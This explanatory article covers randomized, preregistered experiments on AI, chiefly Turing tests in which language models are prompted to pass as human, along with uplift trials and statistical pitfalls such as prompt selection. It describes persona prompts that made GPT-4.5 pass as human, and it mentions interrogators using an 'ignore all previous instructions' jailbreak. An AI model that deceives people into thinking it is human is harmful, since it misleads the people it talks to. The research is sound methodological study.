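# Preregistered randomized experiments for measuring AI capabilities

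## Which claims about AI need an experiment with people?

Some claims about AI are partly claims about people, such as "People cannot tell this chatbot from a human." Researchers can't settle this claim by inspecting the chatbot alone, because it depends on people's judgments. They test such claims with randomized experiments, in which they recruit participants, randomly assign them to the AI system or to something else, and compare the results. Many also preregister the experiment by filing a dated public record of their hypotheses, design, exclusions and planned analysis before they see the data. These methods come from medicine, psychology and economics.

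A typical result comes from *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Volunteers, called interrogators, exchanged text messages for five minutes with a hidden partner, called the witness, and then said whether the witness was a human or a machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to be human in 54 percent of its games, a share known as its pass rate.

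GPT-4's pass rate of 54 percent is hard to interpret alone. The interrogators were workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and chatbot engineers might have done better. In the same experiment, real people had a pass rate of only 67 percent, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, had 22 percent. Without those two numbers, a reader could not rule out that the interrogators called nearly everyone human. If the interrogators had guessed by tossing a coin, the pass rate would average 50 percent, and in a hundred games, about as many as GPT-4 played, it would reach 54 percent or more roughly one time in four.

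Last, a reader needs to know whether the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. An earlier exploratory study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), tested GPT-4 with many prompts (the written instructions that tell a model how to behave) and found that the pass rate varied widely between them. When researchers try many prompts and report only the best pass rate, luck inflates that rate. The 2023 paper called its result ambiguous and planned a preregistered follow-up. Jones and Bergen registered five hypotheses before running the 2024 test, and their paper reports that two of them failed.

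### Benchmarks and experiments

Most published measurements of AI involve no human participants. A benchmark gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a program or a grader scores its answers against an answer key. A benchmark is the right way to test a claim such as "this model answers medical exam questions correctly". It costs little to run, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it.

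A model's benchmark score can mislead when it is read as evidence about the people who use the model. The clearest example so far is a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote ten short scenarios in which a patient must decide whether to seek care, and doctors set the correct answers. They first gave the full scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models have since overtaken. Working alone, these models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. The team then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through the scenarios either with one of the models or with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and the control group did better.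 The groups did not differ measurably in how well they chose what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

The transcripts suggest two points at which information was lost. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the participant's first message left out part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants often failed to include it in their final answer. A benchmark tests neither step, because it gives the model the complete question and scores the model's own answer. Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the failure. They scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and those scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. When they replaced the participants with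 language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results.

A claim about AI needs an experiment with people when its outcome is something a person believes, decides or manages to do. Most of these experiments are of two kinds. In tests of imitation or influence, the AI system acts on the participant, and researchers measure whether the participant takes it for human or changes an opinion after talking to it. In uplift trials, the participant uses the AI system as a tool, and researchers measure how access to it changes performance on a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same criterion to distinguish benchmarks, which assess a model's outputs against a fixed test set, from these trials, which randomly assign people access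 to AI and measure the effect on them.

The word "uplift" implies a benefit, but access to AI sometimes makes no difference or does harm, as in the medical trial. The field is small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven examined in some way whether AI could help an attacker. Participant numbers ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

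### Turing's game and the 2014 "pass"

The imitation tests descend from a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something less vague, and he started from a parlour game. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. They communicate by typed messages so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

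This is a three-party test, since the interrogator questions two witnesses and chooses between them. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used this format with newer models. In the simpler two-party test, such as the 2024 experiment with GPT-4, the interrogator questions and judges a single witness. Turing's version also includes a benchmark, which is the interrogator's error rate in the game between the man and the woman. The machine has to match that rate. Turing also sketched the experiment, which would use a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right.

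Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, took him at his word. In a preregistered study at a New Zealand university, they ran 37 games of each kind with no time limit. Only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human, a far lower rate than the 54 percent in the 2024 test. But the two studies differed in the number of witnesses, the time allowed, the participants and the version of the model, so we can't tell from these figures which difference mattered most.

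Much of the later confusion comes from a different passage in Turing's paper. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast about technology around the year 2000, but people came to treat the equivalent error rate, at least 30 percent, as a pass mark.

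The best-known use of that pass mark was on 7 June 2014 at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each held five pairs of simultaneous five-minute chats. In each pair, one chat was with a person and the other was with one of five competing programs. A program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled ten of the judges. The next day, the University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, by fooling 33 percent of the judges against a threshold of 30 percent.

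The organisers, Warwick and Shah, later defended the threshold in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They conceded that the passage reads more like a prediction, but argued that it is the only place where Turing gave numbers for the game. Temtsin and colleagues call the threshold a misreading of Turing, as do Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) in *Who are you?*. Turing's text supports the critics, because he stated his comparison between the two games separately and began the sentence containing the 70 percent figure with "I believe".

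The scoring was generous too. Judges could mark a partner as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah counted "unsure" as a point for the machine. They noted that a program could therefore pass by staying silent. At the same event, a technical fault made the program Cleverbot send blank replies, and the judge marked it "unsure". Judges could also call both partners human, and did so in at least one of Eugene's ten successes, so the 33 percent is not the share of judges who preferred Eugene to a real person. The science writer Bennie Mols, one of the thirty judges, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the test was too vague to count as truly scientific, and asked whether a chatbot should be allowed to pretend to be a child.

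### What chance can do

Eugene passed the 30 percent threshold by one judge, since nine out of thirty is exactly 30 percent. Whether such a small margin means anything is a statistical question, and tossing a coin is a simple enough example to introduce the terms.

Suppose someone tosses a coin twenty times and gets thirteen heads. To test whether the coin is biased, researchers usually start with the null hypothesis, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the expected ten heads as this one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. For thirteen heads it is 0.26, so a fair coin would give a result at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is no higher than a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05. With twenty tosses and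 that cut-off, a result is significant if there are at least fifteen heads or at most five.

The rule can go wrong in two ways. A fair coin will land outside those limits about 4 times in 100, and the tosser will then announce a bias that does not exist. This is a type I error. A type II error is the opposite mistake, missing a bias that is real. If the coin in truth lands heads 70 percent of the time, twenty tosses will produce a significant result only about 42 percent of the time. That 42 percent is the statistical power of the experiment against a bias of that size. A hundred tosses would raise it to about 98 percent. (How large an experiment has to be is a subject of its own.)

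A confidence interval is often more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of values that the data do not reject at the chosen cut-off. If a coin lands heads 13 times in 20 flips, the 95 percent interval for its true rate of heads runs from about 43 to 82 percent, so the data are consistent with both a fair coin and a heavily biased one. The "95 percent" means that, over many experiments whose assumptions hold, about 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

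Wellyanto and colleagues built a chatbot to imitate a member of their team and asked twenty friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. Thirteen chose the real person, the same count as the thirteen heads. The team reported that this did not differ from chance and rightly said that the experiment was powered only for large effects. The result does not show that friends cannot tell the difference. A high p-value means that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, but the same data may be just as ordinary under many other hypotheses, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Even people with statistical training often make these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,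 and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statisticians, and found such errors in every group.

By the same arithmetic, the ten successes in thirty announced in 2014 give a 95 percent interval of roughly 19 to 51 percent. A program that fools only a quarter of all possible judges, well short of the organisers' own threshold, would still fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five. If all five programs tested were that weak and their results were independent, the chance that at least one of them "passed" would be about two in three. Greenland and colleagues point out that interpreting a p-value requires assuming, among other things, that nobody selected it for presentation because of its size. Reporting the best of several attempts breaks that assumption unless the analysis accounts for the selection.

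### Four kinds of validity

Chance is only one of the ways an experiment can mislead. Methodologists commonly sort them with a scheme from Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which both Paskov and colleagues and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* apply to AI. Construct validity is the degree to which the treatment and the measurements correspond to what the claim is about. A test of "passing for human" lacks it if the test actually measures tolerance for a child's bad English. Internal validity is the degree to which the difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI system rather than to something else, such as members of the control group quietly using a chatbot. External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. Statistical conclusion validity depends on whether the numbers are precise enough,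 and the analysis sound enough, to support the stated conclusion.

A large sample does not make up for a flaw in an experiment's design. More than 1.5 million people played the online game "Human or Not?", in which they chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. With so many players, chance can hardly explain the main result, that people recognised bots 60 percent of the time. But as Temtsin and colleagues point out, players could also pretend to be bots to mislead each other. Some of the humans were therefore not trying to seem human.

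## How are people matched at random with a human or a machine?

Suppose a website lets visitors choose whether to chat with a person or a chatbot, then asks them whether their partner was human. The chatbot and the people are equally convincing, and both pass for human with 70 percent of novices and 40 percent of chatbot enthusiasts. If enthusiasts make up 80 percent of the visitors who pick the chatbot but only 20 percent of those who pick a person, the chatbot will pass 46 percent of the time and the people 64 percent. This 18-point gap comes entirely from self-selection, because different kinds of visitors chose each partner, and random assignment is the standard remedy.

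Statisticians explain why the remedy works in terms of potential outcomes. Each interrogator has two of them: the verdict they would give after talking to the machine, and the verdict they would give after talking to the human. The effect of the witness on that interrogator is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe it, because an interrogator who plays one game meets only one witness. Researchers can only compare group averages, and the difference between those has two parts:

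*observed difference = average effect of the witness on those who met the machine + the difference the two groups would have shown if everyone had met the human*

In the website example, the first part is zero and the second is minus 18 points. The second part can be large when people choose their own partner, but it is zero on average when a random number generator assigns partners, because the assignment is unrelated to anyone's potential outcomes. The groups in any single experiment will still differ somewhat by chance, and p-values and confidence intervals account for this. The argument also assumes that a verdict depends only on the witness in that game, not on other witnesses that the same person or other people met. This assumption needs checking when participants play several games.

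*Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports this kind of self-selection among applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Working with a recruitment company, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a free choice between the two. Of the applicants who could choose, 78 percent took the AI. They scored lower on the company's tests than those who chose a human (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in language, and 47.54 against 49.77 out of 100 in analytical skills). If the company had offered only the free choice and compared the two groups, it would have wrongly attributed some of this gap to the AI interviewer. Among applicants randomly assigned an interviewer, AI interviews led to slightly more job offers than human interviews (9.73 percent against 8.70 percent).

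One weakness in the evidence on sorting is that applicants took the tests after the interview, so the interviewer may have influenced their scores or who stayed long enough to be tested. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared applicants who had chosen an interviewer with applicants who had been assigned the same kind. They found the same pattern, but three of the four differences were no longer significant after they adjusted for other characteristics.

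### The two five-minute tests

Jones and Bergen used random assignment at several points in the experiments they published in PNAS in May 2026. They ran the same five-minute, three-party test twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and then with 158 workers on Prolific.

Software pairs two participants in an online lobby. One becomes the interrogator and the other the human witness. The software then draws an AI system as the second witness. The interrogator sees two chat windows side by side, writes the first message in each, and has up to five minutes to decide which witness is human. Neither witness can see the other's conversation. At the end the interrogator picks one witness, moves a slider to show how confident they are, and types a reason. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

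Each participant was due to play eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the same two studies, describes the matching rules in more detail. The software never paired the same two people twice, so nobody could recognise a partner's style from an earlier game. If it found no valid partner within five minutes, it sent the participant to the exit survey. As a result, only 213 people, 76 percent of those who played interrogator at least once, completed all four interrogator games.

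The AI witnesses came in four groups, and across their four games interrogators were to meet one system from each:

- ELIZA or GPT-4o, the latter with a minimal prompt
- GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1 (the 405B version), with a minimal prompt
- Llama 3.1 with a persona prompt
- GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt

The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told the model to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak system.

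Under this scheme an interrogator would play, on average, one game with each persona-prompted system and half a game with each of the others. An exploratory study of seven models and five prompts had suggested that the persona-prompted systems would do best, so Jones and Bergen deliberately gave them more games to get the most precise estimates for them. Those two systems ended up with about 250 games each and the other four with 123 to 141. If we treat the games as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for a win rate near one half is about 6 percentage points either way with 250 games and about 9 with 125.

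Spreading the groups across each interrogator's games also limits how much differences in skill can distort the comparison between GPT-4.5 and Llama. Some people are much better at this task than others, so if one set of interrogators had met only GPT-4.5 and another only Llama, a few unusually sharp people in one set could have shifted the result. Most interrogators met both, so their skill affects both win rates about equally. This doesn't apply to the comparison between ELIZA and GPT-4o, because each interrogator was due to meet only one of them.

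The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50 percent. Interrogator accuracy is 100 percent minus the win rate.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% |
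| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% |

These counts add up to 1,023 games, 447 of them with undergraduates. The methods section gives 445, but the difference is too small to matter. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half of its games in both populations, while Llama did so only on Prolific. With the minimal prompt, both models won significantly less than half of their games among the undergraduates but not on Prolific.

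Random assignment supports some comparisons in this table but not others. GPT-4.5's win rate was 37 points higher with the persona prompt than without it. The prompt is the likely explanation, because the software randomly assigned which version an interrogator met and in what order. The gap between the two columns is harder to explain, because participants weren't randomly assigned to be undergraduates, and the two studies also differed in when they ran and in some details of the prompts.

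The interrogators' tactics were not randomly assigned either. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or used a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But as Jones and Bergen point out, the people who tried these tactics may simply have been better interrogators. The problem is even clearer in the 2024 two-party test, where interrogators who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80 percent of the time, perhaps because people make that accusation once they have worked out the answer. To find out whether a tactic works, researchers would have to tell a random half of the interrogators to use it.

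### Keeping side cues out

Random assignment makes the groups of interrogators comparable before the game starts, but the software can still reveal the machine during the game. A language model can produce a paragraph in a second or two, and the experiment would be measuring typing speed if interrogators identified the machine that way.

Jones and Bergen therefore delayed the AI's messages. Each delay was the sum of one second, about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply to mimic typing, about 0.03 seconds per character of the previous message to mimic reading, and a random amount to mimic thinking. A 30-character reply to a 40-character question would thus take a little over 11 seconds plus the thinking time.

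Interrogators pay attention to timing. In the 2024 test, which used the same formula, Jones and Bergen quote one interrogator who was completely confident that GPT-4 was human because it seemed to have taken a while to Google Addis Ababa. Another was equally confident that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies took so long.

In these experiments, the animation showing that the other person is typing started automatically after two to five seconds, whatever the witness was doing. An accurate animation would have revealed who was typing and for how long. All players could send only one message at a time, of at most 300 characters, and the software blocked pasting. These limits ruled out the long, polished answers that people associate with chatbots. The block on pasting also made it harder for a human witness to borrow text from a chatbot.

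In a two-party test, the wait before a game can hint at whether the witness is a human or an AI. A game with an AI can start at once, but a game with a human has to wait until another person joins. To hide this difference, the software in 2024 delayed each AI game by the average wait in the last five games with a human witness. The three-party test doesn't have this problem because every game has to wait for a second person.

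The last cue is what the witness knows. An interrogator on Prolific could ask how much the study pays, and a model that hadn't been told would fail for a reason that has little to do with how well it imitates people. So the prompts included the instructions that human participants saw, a description of the screen, and news from after the model's training data ended. The prompts for the Prolific study also included the pay, $13.75 for about 50 minutes, and those for the student study included the current psychology courses. The software gave each AI witness a name, a city and the languages it spoke, and updated the local time and the time remaining before every message. The minimal prompt and the persona prompt both contained all of this information, so it can't explain why the persona prompt did better.

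How much help of this kind is fair is a matter of judgment, and it affects what the result means. The win rates are for models that were deliberately slowed down and briefed. Without the delay or the briefing, a model would probably be easier to identify as a machine.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed speed as a cue altogether in a Finnish-language test with 36 games. The judge asked one question at a time and saw both answers at the same moment. The prompt also told the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to write about as many words as the human had written. This removed length as a cue, but it also made the imitation easier, since writing as much as a person would is arguably part of the task. In the American tests, the model had to get the length right by following its prompt.

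The Finnish software matched each participant with the next one to log in, and the last with the first, rather than at random. Every judge faced the same model, so there were no treatment groups to unbalance. But friends or colleagues who logged in together could have been paired, and a judge who knows the human witness has an unfair advantage.

### Learning from one game to the next

Having participants play several games gives researchers more data from each person, but it also lets participants learn. The PNAS studies made one kind of learning especially likely because most interrogators met the same persona twice, once played by GPT-4.5 and once by Llama. Anyone who noticed that two supposedly different strangers were both terse, slangy teenagers might have guessed that neither was human.

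Jones and Bergen planned for this in their preregistrations. They would test whether interrogators were more accurate in their second game against a persona-prompted model than in their first and, if so, drop the second games from the analysis. They found no significant effect among the undergraduates (p = 0.109) or the Prolific workers (p = 0.913), so they kept all the games.

Because they fixed the rule in advance, they could not choose which games to count after seeing the win rates. The undergraduates' result still leaned towards a learning effect, and a test with only about a hundred interrogators could easily have missed a modest one. Such an effect would not undermine the main finding, because interrogators who recognised the persona the second time would have caught the machine more often than in a single game. Its true win rates for a first encounter would then be higher than those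 in the table.

The Prolific workers also seem to have improved with practice in general, since their accuracy rose as they completed more games (p = 0.03, in an exploratory analysis). The order was random, so each system was about as likely to come early as late. General practice should therefore have lowered all the win rates by similar amounts and left the comparison between systems roughly intact.

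Participants also got no feedback between rounds. They learned who had been human only after the exit survey, which presumably slowed any learning.

### Where the assignment can leak

The potential outcomes argument applies to the groups as randomly assigned. It no longer strictly holds if people switch groups or leave the analysis for reasons related to how the game went.

The 2024 test did not always keep to its random assignment. The software assigned each participant to be a human witness or to interrogate GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. When an interrogator was due to meet a human and none was available, the software switched them to an AI witness after about 105 seconds. This was a sensible way to avoid wasting paid participants' time, but the people it switched had arrived when few others were online and had waited longer than usual. If people who take part at quiet hours are more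 suspicious, or if a long wait makes them so, switching them lowers the pass rate of the AI they meet and raises the pass rate of the human witnesses. The size of the bias in an AI's pass rate is the share of its interrogators who were switched, multiplied by how much their verdicts differ from the rest. If switched people made up a tenth of GPT-4's interrogators and were 20 points less likely to say "human", they would lower its pass rate by 2 points.

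The usual protection is to count each interrogator in the group they were randomly assigned to, whomever they actually met. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. It restores the balance between the groups but tends to shrink the measured difference between them. If a tenth of the interrogators assigned to a human had in fact met GPT-4, the expected gap between humans and GPT-4 at the 2024 pass rates would fall from 13 percentage points to just under 12.

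In most trials this shrinkage is a safe error, because it makes a treatment look less effective than it is. In a Turing test it favours the machine, which succeeds when interrogators can't tell it from a human. A careful report would therefore give both analyses, by original assignment and by the witness each interrogator actually met, and the number of people who were switched.

Excluding people after assignment can also unbalance the groups. In the PNAS studies Jones and Bergen dropped games in which the interrogator had not exchanged at least two messages with each witness, 7 among the undergraduates and 24 on Prolific. In 2024 they excluded seven people who ended the game before the witness had written anything. They also excluded people who had been in a similar experiment before, which is much less of a worry because past participation can't depend on which witness the software draws.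 Leaving those people out shrinks the sample but doesn't unbalance the groups.

The number of messages in a game, by contrast, can depend on the witness. An interrogator who recognizes ELIZA as a machine after one reply can give a verdict immediately. Dropping that game removes a correct answer and makes ELIZA look more human than it was. Dropping games can also make a machine look less human. If the human witness barely responds, the interrogator may pick the machine as the human by default, and dropping that game removes a win for the machine.

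A worst-case calculation can show which conclusions depend on the excluded games. If all 24 excluded Prolific games had been against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, and the interrogator had been right in every one, its win rate would fall from 75.5 to 64.9 percent, still well above chance. Counting the seven excluded undergraduate games the same way also gives 64.9 percent. Llama's result on Prolific is less robust, since 24 extra losses would lower its win rate from 64.7 to 55.2 percent, which is no longer significantly above 50. The assumption is deliberately extreme, because the excluded games were probably spread over several systems.

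Other researchers check for this kind of bias by comparing the people who remain in each group. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of financial advice, excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check on the instructions for their condition. The instructions differed, so the check could have filtered out different people in each group. The remaining 213 control and 242 treatment participants did not differ significantly in self-rated expertise, initial confidence or initial accuracy.

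In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), only participants who had noticed and read an AI-generated summary answered the questions about trusting it. The researchers tested whether the share who qualified differed between versions of the summary and found no significant difference (p = 0.183). This check and a comparison of the groups' measured characteristics are both worth doing, but neither is conclusive. Groups can match on everything the researchers measured and still differ in something they didn't, and two conditions can lose equal numbers of quite different people.

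No single method of analysis solves the problem either. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) compares several in simulated experiments where some participants pay no attention. Analyzing participants by their original assignment gave effects that were too close to zero, because it averaged engaged and inattentive people together. Keeping only those who passed three attention checks also gave biased estimates when the checks were imperfect. A third method scales up the diluted effect using the share of people who actually received the treatment. It works only if assignment affects the outcome solely through the treatment, and it failed in the simulations where assignment also had an effect in some other way. In the 2024 Turing test, assignment could also have affected the outcome through the long wait.

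### When the AI interviewer broke down

A small experiment from October 2026 shows how hard these choices become when the AI fails. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to be interviewed by text chat by either a trained but non-expert human or a small language model. Both interviewers used the same interface and list of questions to ask how the students seek academic help. The team randomised separately on each day of data collection.

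On the first day, the AI interviewer repeated some questions and sent one student long stretches of text unrelated to the interview. The team discarded that day's four AI-led interviews, kept the four human-led ones, and revised the system before continuing. That left 41 interviews for the analysis, 20 led by the AI and 21 by humans.

The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected about 65 percent more text. Raters scored how specific the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages did not differ significantly (3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the humans).

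The four human-led interviews from the first day were poor. Their answers averaged 98 characters, against 162 in later human-led interviews, and scored 3.21 for specificity, against 3.88. Keeping them while dropping their AI counterparts lowers the human average and makes the AI look better. Guven and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the first day. No conclusion about significance changed, but the range of plausible differences shifted against the AI. With the full data, they could rule out a human advantage in specificity of more than 0.71 points. Without the first day, an advantage of up to 0.94 points, large on a five-point scale, remained possible.

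An analysis by original assignment would put the four failed interviews back, so it would cover everyone randomly assigned to the AI, including those who got a broken version. That is useful for deciding whether to deploy such a system, but less useful for measuring how well the repaired version interviews. To measure that, it is better to leave out the whole first day. Students were randomly assigned within each day, so removing a complete day leaves the comparison on the other days intact.

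Jabarian and Henkel had the same problem on a larger scale. The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7 percent of cases, and another 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Jabarian and Henkel counted all of these applicants in the AI group, which still had the higher rate of job offers. Their result therefore describes what a company could expect from switching to the system, including its failures.

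In both interview experiments, unlike in a Turing test, participants knew whether they were talking to a machine. In the chat experiment, five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. Because the interviewers were assigned at random, having an AI interviewer probably caused the skipping. But the students may have skipped because the AI's questions were repetitive, or because it feels less rude to ignore a machine. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to randomise what they tell participants about the interviewer.

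## What does preregistration prevent, and what does it leave open?

Guven and colleagues published their results with and without the day the AI interviewer broke down, so readers can see how much excluding that day matters. Many decisions of this kind never appear in a paper. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices with several defensible options, where researchers can pick, knowingly or not, the option that gives the most interesting result.

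Experiments on AI have more of them than most, because the researchers also assemble the system they are testing. They can:

- try several prompts and report the one that did best
- switch to another version of the model partway through
- adjust sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is
- exclude games that seem too short or too careless
- stop recruiting when the result looks good, or carry on when it doesn't
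- choose which outcome to emphasise, such as the interrogators' verdicts or their confidence
- decide what counts as passing
- run many statistical tests and write about the ones that worked

Running several tests, stopping as soon as a result is significant, and reporting only some outcomes can each make a chance result look like a real effect. If there are no real effects, a team that runs five independent tests at the usual 0.05 cut-off has a 23 percent chance of at least one significant result. A team that repeats a single test at five evenly spaced points during recruitment, stopping as soon as it is significant, has about a 14 percent chance. Selective reporting is also common. Among published psychology experiments whose original questionnaires are available, about 70 percent left out at least one outcome, and the reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones.

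Researchers can still change their plans after preregistering a study, but readers can see that they did. If a paper uses an exclusion rule that is missing from the registration, readers know the researchers added it later and can ask why.

### The best of 25 prompts

Suppose a team writes 25 prompts for one model and tries each in 40 two-party games. Unknown to the team, the prompts are all equally good, and the model's true pass rate is 35 percent with every one of them. The measured rates will still differ, because 40 games is a small sample. Their standard deviation is

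*√(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.*

By the normal approximation, the highest of 25 such results lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the true rate. The best prompt is therefore expected to show a pass rate of about

*35 + 1.97 × 7.5 ≈ 50 percent.*

If this result were reported alone, it would look as if interrogators take the model for human half the time. The usual 95 percent confidence interval would give readers little warning, because for 20 passes in 40 games it runs from about 35 to 65 percent and barely includes the true rate. Any single prompt has less than a 4 percent chance of reaching 50 percent, but there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one of the 25 will.

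Testing the winning prompt on new games removes the upward bias that comes from picking the best of 25. Each measured rate is the true rate plus some luck, so picking the highest rate also picks the luckiest 40 games. That luck does not carry over to new games with new interrogators, so the prompt's expected pass rate falls back to 35 percent. Its chance of reaching 50 percent in 100 new games is less than 1 in 500. But the team has to commit to one prompt before the new games start. If it retested all 25 and reported the highest rate, that rate would be inflated again.

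Real prompts differ in quality, so the best-scoring prompt in a search is usually better than average, though by less than its score suggests. Longer trials reduce this overestimate. With 400 games per prompt instead of 40, the best of the 25 would be expected to score about 40 percent.

### The search for a GPT-4 prompt

The 2023 exploratory study was a search of this kind. Jones and Bergen put the game on a public website, recruited players through social media, and released new prompts in batches as they learned what led players to identify the models as AI. The first version of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, from October 2023, covered 25 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. The best passed in 41 percent of 79 games. The second version covered 45 combinations, and the best, code-named Dragon, passed in 49.7 percent of 855 games. The worst GPT-4 prompt had a pass rate of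 6 percent.

The website gave successful prompts more and more games, while some weak ones got only about 20. Before each game with an AI, the software drew a random score for every combination, based on its wins and losses so far, and used the combination with the highest score. This is an efficient way to find a good prompt, and it also reduced the problem in the worked example. If 45 equally good prompts had 855 games each, the winner's success rate would be only about 4 points too high on average. The next-best prompt had 39 percent, so luck alone is unlikely to explain Dragon's lead.

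The players' experience is a more serious concern. Interrogators became more accurate with practice, and 709 of Dragon's 855 games were against first-time players, compared with only 87 of 446 for November, an older prompt. Dragon led November by 19 points overall (50 percent to 31), but by only 8 points in first games (51 percent to 43), a gap that chance could easily produce. November's overall rate had also fallen from 40 percent in the first version of the paper to 31 percent in the second. Its rate in first games hardly changed, so the overall drop most likely happened because its later opponents were more experienced.

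Other choices mattered too. The Dragon prompt had a pass rate of 30 percent in 80 games with the temperature lowered from 1 to 0.7, though here again the players may have differed. Jones and Bergen also dropped 2,104 of the 6,845 games, nearly a third, because the interrogator had met an AI in each of the previous three games. Players had told them that they expected another AI after such a run. The exclusion is reasonable, but the reason for it emerged during the experiment, and leaving out suspicious interrogators probably raised the pass rates.

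Whether GPT-4 passed depended on the threshold. Its pass rate of 49.7 percent was well above the 30 percent that people took from Turing's forecast, not significantly different from 50 percent, and significantly below the 66 percent that human witnesses achieved on the same website. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the results could have announced a clear pass or a clear failure. Jones and Bergen discussed all three thresholds and proposed a follow-up with preregistered systems and criteria, randomly sampled participants, and a correction for multiple comparisons.

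### Choosing first and testing second

For the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen slightly edited the Dragon prompt, telling the model that it was a worker on Prolific and adding recent news. They recruited new participants and excluded anyone who had used the website before. They also decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass only if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50 percent and GPT-4's was not. GPT-4's pass rate was 54 percent, which gave no sign that the earlier 49.7 percent had been a fluke.

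Two other predictions based on the exploratory study failed. In the second version of that study, for example, people who said they knew more about language models were better at spotting them (p = 0.012). In the 2024 test, the relationship was not significant (p = 0.869).

The other failed prediction was that GPT-4 would beat its predecessor, GPT-3.5. During the search, GPT-3.5 with the Dragon prompt passed in 4 of 28 games, or 14 percent. In 2024 it passed in 50 percent, statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4. If its true rate had been 50 percent during the search, 4 or fewer passes in 28 games would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the difference must have come from something other than luck. The players were different, the prompt had been edited, and OpenAI may have updated the model. Because both predictions were on record, Jones and Bergen could not quietly drop them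 or claim to have expected the results.

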